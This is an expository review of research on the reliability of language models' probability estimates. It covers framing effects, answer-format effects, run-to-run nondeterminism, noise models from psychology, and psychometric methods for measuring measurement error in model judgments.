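Gain and loss framings give the same information, because subtracting either probability from 100% gives the other. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios in which someone faces an important decision about health, money, legal rights, or education and work. Each scenario set the chance of a good outcome at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. The gain version stated this chance, and the loss version stated the chance that the good outcome would not happen. Seven models recommended for or against the action, or answered "uncertain".

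The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of cases. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases, and all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version, followed by "yes" to "uncertain". The overall rate of change ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

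The models also rated the action's risk from 1 to 5. The loss version raised this rating by 0.29 on average, and the increase was larger when success was less likely, at 0.54 for a 20% chance of success and 0.11 for an 80% chance. Human raters who didn't know which version a response came from also judged that responses to the loss versions presented more risk.

To rule out sampling noise, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three of the models. Two runs of the same version gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for a run of the gain version and a run of the loss version.

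They then tried two remedies on those scenarios. Without them, the gain and loss versions led to different recommendations in 34.2% of matched runs. When the prompt stated both probabilities in a common form, for example a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, the rate fell to 6.7%, about the same as between reruns, and the average difference in risk ratings disappeared. Telling the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them lowered the rate only to 22.8%.

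Showing both numbers works so well partly because it makes the two prompts nearly identical, so their answers should differ only slightly more than reruns of a single prompt do. The remedy is still practical, since a user or a program can add the missing number before the model sees the question. It also depends less on the model following an instruction correctly.

These results concern recommendations made after the prompt had supplied the probability. A small shift in a model's risk estimate could change its answer between "uncertain" and "no", so the 32.4% can't be converted into a shift in percentage points or decibans. The remedy makes the advice more consistent but not necessarily better, and Zhang and colleagues didn't define a correct recommendation for most scenarios.

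Framing matters less in some tasks. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in positive or negative terms, such as "Does X work for Y?" or "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged what each answer concluded about the evidence. The conclusions agreed in 72.0% of pairs with opposite framings, compared with 76.2% of pairs in which a model answered the positive question twice. Opposite framing thus raised disagreement by about 4 percentage points, from nearly 24% to 28%.

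Several differences could explain why Yun and colleagues' results contrast with those of Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, which keeps repeated answers similar, whereas Yun and colleagues used each model's default settings. The model that judged the answers may also have made errors. A summary of trial results should limit how far the wording can sway the answer, while advice about a risky decision leaves more room for judgment. Half of Yun and colleagues' single-question templates also fail the equivalence test because they report different claims, such as that a relative's treatment "worked great" or "didn't work". A model could reasonably give such a claim a little weight, although the claim should not change its account of what the trials found. The effect grew when a simulated user kept pressing the same view over several turns.

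### One estimate or several

The answer format can change a probability even when the evidence and the question stay the same. When Jhang asked for a single estimate, many answers were at the ends of the scale. Jhang also asked for five estimates, each weighted by the probability the model assigned to it, and took their weighted average. The table shows the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95%, and the average movement in the expected direction when the model was given the new sentence.

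| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14% | 4% | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24% | 18% | 22.0 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 39% | 23% | 26.6 | 24.1 |
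| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 32% | 23% | 28.3 | 24.6 |

Extreme answers became less common in all 15 configurations, which leaves more room to measure the effect of new evidence. But the average movement shrank in all of them except Claude Sonnet 5.5. The decrease was small for the larger commercial models and severe for the two small models at the top of the table.

Averaging explains part of the loss, because it pulls both high and low answers towards the middle. In one case, a new sentence said that an older woman with a computer was at an Apple Store counter, which should have lowered the probability of the claim about her. Gemma 4's highest-weighted estimate fell from 75% to 15%, but the model also gave some weight to estimates of 35% and 55%, in case she had brought her own laptop in for repair. The weighted average therefore fell by only 17 points, and an unweighted average of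 the same five estimates rose by 17 points.

Using only the highest-weighted estimate recovered some or all of the lost movement in most configurations. For gpt-oss-120b, it gave slightly more movement than a single estimate did. It didn't help OLMo-2, whose highest-weighted estimate moved by only about 5.5 points. OLMo-2's weights also didn't add up to about 1 in more than 70% of its answers, so it may have been unable to follow the format.

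Using five estimates instead of one also reduced one problem in the small models but worsened another. With a single estimate, Qwen3-8B gave the same number before and after a supporting sentence 23% of the time, perhaps because both answers fell on the same round number. With five estimates, this happened only 5% of the time, but the share of supporting sentences that moved the answer the wrong way rose from 14% to 34%. The overall share of updates in the right direction stayed at 66%.

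The captions have no correct probabilities, so it is unknown whether the less extreme answers are better. Some claims are almost certain, and a format that moves every answer towards the middle would make the answers to those claims less accurate. As a test, Jhang proposes adding information that should have no effect, such as an irrelevant number. A better format would reduce the response to this information while keeping the response to real evidence, whereas a format that only moves answers towards the middle would reduce both.

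A smaller experiment with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini suggests alternatives that use less compute. On 30 pairs, asking for five estimates without weights preserved most of the movement, but the estimates were much closer together. Asking for two to four sentences of reasoning before a single estimate reduced extreme answers from 13% to 9% in one model and from 18% to 11% in the other. It also made both models better at distinguishing supporting sentences from opposing ones, while the average movement changed little.

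The spread of the five estimates may express the model's uncertainty. As this would predict, in nine of the 15 configurations the estimates moved closer together after the model "learned" something and stayed further apart after it received the same information as hearsay. The differences were small, and several small models didn't show the pattern.

Multiple-choice questions also require an arbitrary choice of label for each option. In 13 of the question pairs in Kang's audit, the model had to answer A or B, and Kang ran each of these pairs twice with the letters swapped. For four of them, the model satisfied the QQ equality with one assignment of letters but not the other. The 39-point fall in the earlier example is an average over the two versions. When the question order changed, the probability of yes fell by about 68 points with one assignment and about 9 with the other.

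## Variation between runs of the same prompt

A language model can give different probabilities from one run to the next even when the evidence, wording and answer format stay the same. Some of this variation comes from the model and some from the systems around it.

### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the most obvious source of variation between runs. Suppose a model at temperature one is about to write a two-digit percentage whose first digit has a 60% chance of being 6 and a 40% chance of being 7. Two runs will then produce different first digits 48% of the time.

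If the model reasons before it answers, random sampling affects the answer much earlier. One early token can determine whether the model starts from a company's recent growth or from how often such targets are met, and the rest of the reasoning builds on that start. By the time the model reaches the final number, the reasoning may have almost determined its digits, so most of the variation between runs comes from differences in the reasoning.

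Web search adds another source of variation, because search results change and the model chooses its own queries. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, examined a forecasting agent built on GPT-5.4. (An agent is a model that can use tools such as a search engine.) Only about half of the GPT-5.4 agent's share-price forecasts for 22 April 2026 counted a ceasefire with Iran as a factor, although the news was driving a broad market rally and often appeared in its own search summaries. These forecasts answered different questions, but two runs of the same question can also differ because one omits a factor that the other includes.

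Runs made weeks apart may use different versions of a model, since a vendor can update a model without changing its name. *CFOs Meet LLMs* guards against this by repeating its whole exercise with Gemma 4, an open model that the researchers ran on a university's computers so that nobody else could change their copy.

### Why temperature zero doesn't remove all of it

At temperature zero, the model chooses tokens without randomness. At higher temperatures, a user can get the same random draws each time by fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random draws. The token probabilities can also differ slightly between runs.

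The differences come from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argues that the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's many cores finish their work is not the main cause of variation between runs, although it is a common explanation. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

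One explanation for the variation is that servers save time by processing requests from several users in one batch, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. The server would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a user can't see or control other users' requests.

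Rounding differences between runs are usually too small to change the output. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a change in the last stored digit can reverse their order, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. If the tie is between 5 and 6 as the first digit of a percentage, the answer might change from 58% to 62%. In a reasoning model, the tie can occur anywhere in the text before the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought, and changing the number or version of the GPUs can also change the responses.

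Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab did this for Qwen3-8B and got identical outputs in 1,000 runs, with an overhead of about 62%. The team behind SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead, which checks outputs only for users who need repeatable answers and redoes them where necessary.

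Repeatable output doesn't make the model any more certain. If the model gives the digits 5 and 6 nearly equal probability, a perfectly repeatable system prints the same one every time, which hides the near tie. The answer can also still change if the search results or the model change.

### Five runs of a forecasting agent

AuditForecast, the agent that Cao and colleagues studied, starts each forecast by looking up the current situation, picking a simple statistical model and calculating a base probability. It then looks for relevant facts that the base probability leaves out, merges any that share a cause, and gives each one an odds multiplier. A program multiplies the base odds by these numbers, as in Turing's calculations.

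One question was whether Apple's share price would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The agent started from a price of $296.71 and a typical daily movement of 1.53%, which gave a base probability of 23.6%.

| Step | Odds multiplier | Change | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base probability | – | – | 23.6% |
| Weak overnight market | 0.85 | −0.7 dB | 20.8% |
| Earlier failures to stay above $300 | 0.78 | −1.1 dB | 17.0% |
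| Strong earnings and share buybacks | 1.12 | +0.5 dB | 18.6% |

The price did not close above $300. On 562 Polymarket questions, AuditForecast with GPT-5.4 had a Brier score of 0.1225, compared with 0.1342 for an ordinary search agent using the same model and 0.1494 for the market prices.

Cao and colleagues measured stability by running the full process, including the web search, five times on each of 50 Polymarket questions. The results therefore reflect differences in what the agent found as well as in how it reasoned. The standard deviation between runs averaged 4.1 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 3.9 with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. If the variation is roughly normal, two runs with a standard deviation of 4 points differ by 4.5 points on average. The standard deviation was below 10 points for 94% to 96% of the questions, or all but two or three of the 50. A user who runs the agent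 once can't tell whether their question is one of these exceptions.

Some choices inside the process have little effect on the answer. The agent can estimate a share's typical daily movement from recent prices, option prices or a mixture. It used a mixture for Apple, but recent prices alone would have given a base probability of 22.6%, and option prices alone 24.4%. When another factor appeared in several runs, the runs agreed on its direction in 86% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 88% with GPT-5.4-mini. Disagreements about direction matter little if the multipliers are close to 1, since the difference between 1.05 and 0.95 is only 0.4 dB.

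The ordinary search agent was not included in the stability test, so it is unknown whether AuditForecast's structure makes its forecasts steadier than that agent's. Rerunning a prompt also does not reveal errors that every run shares. On the Apple question, three other research agents gave 43%, 45% and 75%, a much wider spread than AuditForecast usually shows between runs.

### Three runs for each finance chief

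In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, GPT-5.4 played the chief financial officer of a particular company on a particular date and rated its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, with web search turned on. It did this three times for each of 6,075 cases. About 96% of the variance in the scores came from differences between cases, and about 4% came from differences between runs of the same case.

A 4% share corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4 points between runs. The average standard deviation was lower, at 2.22 points, because standard deviations calculated from only three runs tend to be too small and averaging them gives little weight to the most scattered cases.

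The prompt probably helped keep the scores steady. Where possible, it included the officer's answers to earlier surveys and the model's earlier predictions for that officer, and it told the model to rely heavily on the officer's answers. A user who asks about a new event gives the model no earlier answers to rely on.

The 96% also depends on how much the cases differ. The scores covered more than two decades of booms and recessions and had a standard deviation of 16 points. If the standard deviation between cases had been only 5 points, the same noise would have made up about a third of the variance instead of 4%.

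### How a little noise changes a conclusion

Variation between runs matters more when someone bases a decision on the probability estimate. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight data series that might help predict them. Each agent wrote and ran its own code, built a forecasting model, and concluded whether that model would beat the historical average over the following months. The agents had no internet access, so differences in search results could not cause their conclusions to vary.

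Liu ran each agent three times on 40 of these datasets. In half of them, nothing predicted the returns, and in the other half, one series weakly predicted them.

| Agent | All three runs agreed, no signal | All three runs agreed, weak signal | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% |
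| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | 47% |

The last figure for Qwen3-32B follows from the other two in its row, because when three yes-or-no answers don't all match, two of the three pairs disagree. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so the conclusion of a single Qwen run on these datasets was barely repeatable.

After allowing for whether a signal was present, differences between runs accounted for 26% of the variance in Opus's conclusions, 41% in Sol's and 46% in Terra's. These shares are far above the 4% for the optimism scores, partly because a small change in the evidence either leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged or reverses it.

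The agents also stated a probability that their model would win. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents in the main experiments, the agent concluded yes exactly when this probability was at least 50%. The next table shows how such a cut-off affects a forecast whose runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, about the same as AuditForecast's.

| Average over many runs | Chance that one run falls below 50% | Chance that two runs disagree |
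|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 31% | 43% |
| 55% | 11% | 19% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1% |

The noise is the same in every row, but the conclusion is close to random at 52% and almost always the same at 60%. A high rate of disagreement between runs can therefore mean that the agent is noisy or that many of its cases lie near the cut-off.

Small shifts in probability may not explain all the reversals Liu found. When the commercial agents concluded yes, their stated probabilities averaged between 59% and 69%, so many were well above 50%. An agent may also reach its conclusion first and then choose a number to match. If so, a different analysis could change the probability a lot.

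OpenAI offered Sol and Terra only under undated names, so Liu could not be sure that the models stayed the same throughout the study. For a later experiment, Liu therefore reran both on the datasets without a signal. Sol wrongly reported that it could beat the average in 20% of them, up from 16% originally, and Terra did so in 41%, down from 44%. These changes are small enough to be due to chance.

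### Two models of noisy judgment

People also give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Psychologists have proposed that people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining examples and counting how many fit. Two theories of this process predict both the average answer and how much the answers vary.

*Probability theory plus noise* assumes that people count correctly but sometimes misread a memory. Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, describe a person with *m* memories who misreads each one with probability *d*. If *P* is the share of memories that really contain the event, then:

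average answer = (1 − 2*d*)*P* + *d*

variance = *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*

Suppose someone remembers 100 days, of which 10 were rainy, and misreads one memory in ten. On average, they count one rainy day as dry and nine dry days as rainy, so they count 18 rainy days and answer 18% instead of 10%. Rainy and dry days are equally likely to be misread, but there are more dry days. For an event in 90 of the 100 memories, the average answer is 82%, and at 50% the errors cancel. Random noise therefore pulls average answers towards 50%, and averaging the person's repeated answers can't recover the original 10%.

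In this version, the amount of variation doesn't depend on *P*. With 100 memories and *d* = 0.1, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points at every value of *P*. The variation does depend on *P* if the person reads only a random sample of *N* memories, as *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) describes. The formula for the average answer, *M*, stays the same, but if the draws are independent, the variance becomes *M*(1 − *M*)/*N*, which is largest when *M* is 50%.

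Zhu and colleagues propose a different reason for the pull towards the middle. In their theory, the *Bayesian sampler*, people read their examples correctly but know that a small sample is unreliable. Someone who has thrown a ball at a coconut once and hit it shouldn't conclude that they will always hit it. The person therefore adds *β* imaginary successes and *β* imaginary failures to the *N* examples before working out the share. With *β* = 1, one hit in one throw becomes two in three, or 67%. On average:

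average answer = [*N*/(*N* + 2*β*)]*P* + *β*/(*N* + 2*β*)

variance = *NP*(1 − *P*)/(*N* + 2*β*)²

The two theories predict the same average whenever *d* = *β*/(*N* + 2*β*). For instance, eight examples with *β* = 1 give the same averages as a misreading rate of 0.1. The table compares the theories for these values, with a sample of eight in both.

| Underlying probability | Average answer, both theories | Standard deviation, misread memories | Standard deviation, Bayesian sampler |
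|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10.6 points | 0 |
| 10% | 18% | 13.6 points | 8.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 17.7 points | 14.1 points |
| 90% | 82% | 13.6 points | 8.5 points |
| 100% | 90% | 10.6 points | 0 |

Both theories predict an *inverted U*, in which answers vary most at middle probabilities and least near 0% and 100%. Larger samples lower the whole curve. Its shape depends on the scale used to measure the variation. For the Bayesian sampler, the 14.1 points at an average of 50% and the 8.5 points at an average of 82% both equal about 2.5 decibans, so a researcher who measured noise in decibans could miss the inverted U over much of the range.

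*How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* uses the variance between people's repeated judgments to estimate how many examples they draw each time. By the same method, a standard deviation of 4 percentage points around an average estimate of 50% corresponds to about 156 examples, if the person adds no imaginary examples and misreads none.

### The inverted U in language models

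Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models show the same pattern. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2, all long since superseded. The questions were about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and political or economic events by 2025, such as Greece leaving the European Union. Some questions modified or combined events using "and", "or" and "not". The models had to reply with only a number, and they answered each question five times at temperature one.

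In all four models, the answers varied most when their average was near 50%. In both families, the larger model's answers varied less and were less biased towards 50%.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the models behave like Bayesian samplers. Their argument relies on de Finetti's result, which assumes that a model's input is exchangeable. They concede that this may not hold at the level of tokens, and the order effects in later models are evidence that it often doesn't. A model also samples tokens rather than remembered events when it writes a number, so an estimate of *N* for a model would describe how steady its answers are but not how it produced them.

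The inverted U is weak evidence for any particular mechanism, because many kinds of noise would produce one. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so answers that average 2% have much less room to vary than answers that average 50%. The largest possible variance for an average of *M* is *M*(1 − *M*), which is also an inverted U. Each question was also run only five times, so its measured standard deviation is typically off by about a third.

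The newer measurements don't show whether current models follow the same curve. AuditForecast's 4 points is an average over all 50 questions. If many of them had nearly certain answers, which vary little, the spread for a forecast near 50% would be larger than 4 points. A direct test would need questions from across the scale and dozens of runs of each. The shape of the curve matters most for decisions with a cut-off at 50%, because if it is an inverted U, forecasts vary most where a small change reverses the conclusion.

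## How to measure the reliability of a model's probabilities

Decision analysts, who ask people for probabilities to use in calculations, had to deal with unstable answers long before language models existed. *State of the Art—Encoding Subjective Probabilities* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1983) argued that the usual ways of asking for probabilities are methods of psychological measurement. A stated probability can therefore be treated like a score on a psychological test and evaluated with *psychometrics*, the theory that psychologists use to evaluate their tests. The paper reviewed studies of experts and nonexperts and related the results to the idea that people's probabilities are vague. Someone with a vague belief could honestly answer 60% one day and 65% the next.

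*An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* (1993) tested how reliably people judge probabilities when they express them as numbers, pie diagrams and odds. The design separated random variation from systematic change, such as the effect of practice. People's answers were reliable in all three formats, by every measure the researchers used. But the probabilities also fell slightly over time, which the researchers linked to a decrease in overconfidence.

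*Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* compared a scale from 0 to 100 with two seven-point rating scales. People's answers were just as reliable on the rating scales, despite the coarser steps.

### True scores and errors

Classical test theory describes each reading as the sum of two parts:

reading = true score + error

The errors average zero and are unrelated to the true scores, so the variances add up:

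variance of readings = variance of true scores + variance of errors

*Reliability* is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the readings. It runs from 0, when the readings are pure noise, to 1, when they contain no error. The *standard error of measurement* (SEM) is the square root of the error variance. It has the same units as the readings, which here are percentage points.

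A model's true score on a question is the average of its probabilities over all acceptable prompts and runs. The name is misleading, because this average can be wrong. If a model averages 80% for an event that has a 30% chance of happening, its true score is 80%, and the 50-point mistake does not count as measurement error.

Measuring reliability across prompts requires deciding which prompts are acceptable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires all versions of a prompt to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. This standard allows paraphrasing the question. It rules out asking for five estimates instead of one, which changes the answer format, and presenting a fact as hearsay, which changes the information. For exchangeable evidence, it is natural to accept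 every order.

The choice of prompts depends on the purpose. A company whose product always uses the same prompt may care only about the average over runs of that prompt. A researcher who wants to describe what a model believes needs a wider set of prompts, because the belief doesn't depend on one particular wording.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adapts two traditional kinds of reliability to language models. *Test-retest reliability* is consistency across runs of the same prompt with the same settings. *Parallel-forms reliability* is consistency across prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Both tests are still necessary when the temperature is set to zero.

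Researchers often measure both kinds with a correlation, which can miss a systematic change. Suppose a model answers three questions with 20%, 50% and 80%. A month later, after the vendor has updated it, it answers the same questions with 30%, 60% and 90%. The correlation between the two sets is 1, although every answer has risen by 10 percentage points. The slow fall in people's probabilities in the 1993 experiment is the same kind of change.

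The *intraclass correlation* can detect such a shift. In its simplest form, it is the share of variance in individual readings that comes from differences between questions. In this example it is 0.95, and the SEM is 7.1 points. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model, for repeated runs on a coding benchmark.

### Splitting the error into its sources

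Classical test theory has a single error term, so it can't show whether order, wording or sampling noise is the main source of error. *Generalizability theory* splits the error into named sources, called *facets*. A *generalizability study* estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and a *decision study* then uses those estimates to predict the error of other ways of measuring. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) applies the method to essays scored by people and language models.

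The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method. They describe the probabilities that a model gives to a varied set of questions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between questions | 0.0600 | 24.5 points |
| Order of the evidence | 0.0030 | 5.5 points |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.0025 | 5.0 points |
| Run | 0.0016 | 4.0 points |

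The last three variances measure how much the answer to one question moves when only the order, only the wording or only the run changes. The figure for runs is close to the 4 points Cao and colleagues measured for their forecasting agent.

A single reading uses one order, one wording and one run, so its error variance is 0.0030 + 0.0025 + 0.0016 = 0.0071. The SEM is the square root of this, 0.084, or 8.4 percentage points. The reliability is 0.0600 / (0.0600 + 0.0071) = 0.89.

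Averaging divides each variance by the number of different orders, wordings or runs that go into the average. Running one prompt ten times divides only the run variance by ten, so the error variance is 0.0030 + 0.0025 + 0.00016 = 0.00566. If the user instead writes four wordings, picks four orders and runs each of the 16 combinations once, it is 0.0030/4 + 0.0025/4 + 0.0016/16 = 0.001475.

| Method | SEM | Reliability |
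|---|---|---|
| One reading | 8.4 points | 0.89 |
| Ten runs of one prompt | 7.5 points | 0.91 |
| 16 runs, four orders crossed with four wordings | 3.8 points | 0.98 |
| 16 runs, a new order each time, four wordings | 3.0 points | 0.99 |

Even an unlimited number of reruns would leave an SEM of 7.4 points, because every run would have the same order and wording. The last row has a lower SEM than the row above it because it averages over 16 orders instead of four. New orders are easier to add than new wordings, because a program can shuffle the list, but somebody has to write each new wording and check that it means the same thing.

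The SEM also shows how far apart two probabilities must be before the difference is likely to be real. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculates a *minimum detectable difference* of 1.96 × √2 × SEM, which assumes that the errors are independent and roughly normal. In this example, the minimum detectable difference is 23 points with one reading of each question and 11 points with four orders crossed with four wordings.

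A researcher can estimate the variances from pairs of answers. If the researcher runs the same prompt twice for many questions, half the average squared difference between the two answers is the run variance. If only the wording changes between the two answers, half the average squared difference is the run variance plus the wording variance, so subtracting the run variance gives the wording variance. In the example, the average squared differences would be 0.0032 for reruns, 0.0082 for new wordings and 0.0092 for new orders. Detecting interactions, such as a wording that matters only when the strongest evidence comes last, requires a fully crossed design.

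### Shifts that all questions share

The example assumes that a change in wording raises some answers and lowers others. A wording could also raise every answer by 5 percentage points. This would not change how ten events rank by likelihood if they were all judged with that wording, but it could mislead someone who acts whenever a probability exceeds 50%. Psychometricians therefore distinguish *relative error*, which leaves out shifts that all questions share, from *absolute error*, which includes them.

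Anand reports a measurement with very little relative error but a large shift. Language models judged pairs of answers from AI systems, with each pair shown in both orders. With enough questions, a single judge would have had a reliability of 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The reliability was high because each system appeared equally often in both positions, which cancelled the advantage. Showing every pair in only one order would not have ensured this balance.

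A shared shift is also harder to estimate. Adding questions helps to estimate the size of a wording effect that varies from question to question, but if the effect is the same for all questions, only adding wordings helps. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a study of 210 answers in which a judge received its instructions in three wordings. The estimated wording variance was right on average, at about 0.18, but its standard deviation across simulated studies was also 0.18. Reliability estimates from individual studies mostly ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, even though the simulated judge was the same every time.

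### How the choice of questions changes reliability

Reliability depends on the questions as well as on the model. The first set of questions in the worked example was varied, and its true scores had a standard deviation of 24.5 points. Suppose a researcher tests the same model on questions that are all about equally uncertain, with a variance between questions of only 0.005 (a standard deviation of 7 points). The reliability of a single reading falls from 0.89 to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0071) = 0.41. The SEM is still 8.4 points, because the model's answers are as steady as before.

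Psychometricians call this *range restriction*. A bathroom scale with an error of one kilogram can easily distinguish adults from children, but it ranks jockeys poorly because their weights are so similar. Both results are correct, since reliability measures how well the readings separate the things in the set. A reliability of 0.41 is still a problem for someone who has to rank the similar questions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the correlation between a measure and anything else can't exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. That limit is 0.64 for the similar questions and 0.94 for the varied ones.

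*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), which counts the brands that models recommend, reports a similar contrast. The average of five runs had a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions, but only 0.27 (interval 0.00 to 0.52) across five versions of one question about gifts. The lower reliability may come partly from noisier answers to the gift question. The variance between runs was about equal to the average count for that question, but less than a third of the average count for the 250 questions.

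Żatuchin also recommends that, to reach a reliability of 0.80, the number of runs should be four times the ratio of run variance to variance between prompts. For the gift question, this means about 54 runs at the estimate of 0.27, and 19 even at the top of the interval. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data. Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a product that includes the method.

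The reliability of about 0.96 for the optimism scores in *CFOs Meet LLMs* also depended on the mix of cases. The model's scores varied much less among officers answering the survey for the first time, because the prompt contained no earlier answers from them. Within a single quarter, the model's scores for these officers had a standard deviation of roughly 4 points, about a quarter of the spread among the human answers. If the noise between runs was the same for them as for everyone else, a single score distinguished these officers from one another with a reliability of only about 0.6.

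Zhu demonstrates the same problem with KR-20, a coefficient that researchers can calculate without knowing the right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists of ten points, and Zhu analysed the 180 answers for which the model returned usable marks. The answers were artificial, so Zhu knew which points each one contained. KR-20 measures *internal consistency*, which is high when an answer that earns one point also tends to earn the others.

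KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same as Claude, so Claude's score alone doesn't show that it was a mediocre judge. In simulations with Claude's error rate of 4.7%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality. A judge with a 20% error rate scored 0.457 on varied answers, about the same as the 0.451 that a judge with a 10% error rate scored on more similar answers.

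The close match between Claude's coefficient and the correct one was partly luck. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but Claude's errors clustered in particular answers and questions. This clustering raised the coefficient, because a mistake repeated across one answer looks like a real difference between answers. Claude's errors were also almost all too lenient, giving credit for 10.4% of the missing points and overlooking only 0.1% of those present. KR-20 can't reveal this leniency.

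Reliability measured by varying the prompt still depends on the questions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives a judge the same material with the original prompt, a version with a typo, a version with an extra line break and a paraphrase, and treats each version as one item on a test. The paper interprets a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to be a judge. Zhu objects because the figure also depends on how much the judged samples differ.

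A published reliability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the spread of the questions, while the SEM transfers more easily from one set of questions to another. Anand adds a statistical reason to prefer an error in the units of the score, which is that it can be estimated more precisely. A study of 42 systems had hundreds of thousands of judgments for estimating the error, but only 42 systems for estimating how much systems differ. The uncertainty was about 7% for the minimum detectable difference and more than 100% for the variance between systems.

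### Perfect reliability from an unchanged prompt

A model that always returns the same text for the same prompt has a test-retest reliability of 1, whatever the quality of its answers. In an early trial, Zhu had a judge mark 20 answers twice and got identical scores. The coefficient of 1.000 does not show whether the judge would give the same marks under a different instruction.

*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports the same coefficient for models that produced identical outputs in 40 repeats, and 0.929 for models whose outputs varied. It labels this "code-stability" to avoid suggesting that the models would also be consistent across different versions of the test.

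Repeating a request does not always produce a new reply. Anand sent requests through a service that stored earlier replies, and at first 99.8% of the repeated requests returned a stored reply, so the noise between runs appeared to be zero. Anand discovered the problem only because each reply carried an identification number.

An unchanged prompt also inflates reliability in less extreme cases, such as the worked example. Suppose a researcher runs one prompt per question twice, with the same order and wording both times. The effects of order and wording then look like real differences between questions. The variance between questions appears to be 0.0600 + 0.0030 + 0.0025 = 0.0655, and the error variance appears to be 0.0016. The researcher would report a reliability of 0.98 and an SEM of 4.0 points, when the correct figures for one reading are 0.89 and 8.4 points.

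To measure how much a model's judgments depend on wording, the researcher has to change the prompt. In one of Zhu's simulations, a judge always gave the same marks for the same wording, but its marks changed when the wording did. Rerunning the same prompt would have given a reliability of 1, while the estimates from the study with three wordings averaged 0.87.

### Measured sources of error in model judgments

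Several studies have split the variance of language models' judgments into parts, mostly for models that grade other models. Messing analysed a safety benchmark in which three judges decided whether each of 141 responses was safe. The shares below refer to the variance of the benchmark's average score.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
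| Judges disagreeing about particular responses | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording | 12.4% |
| Wording, averaged over judges | under 0.5% |

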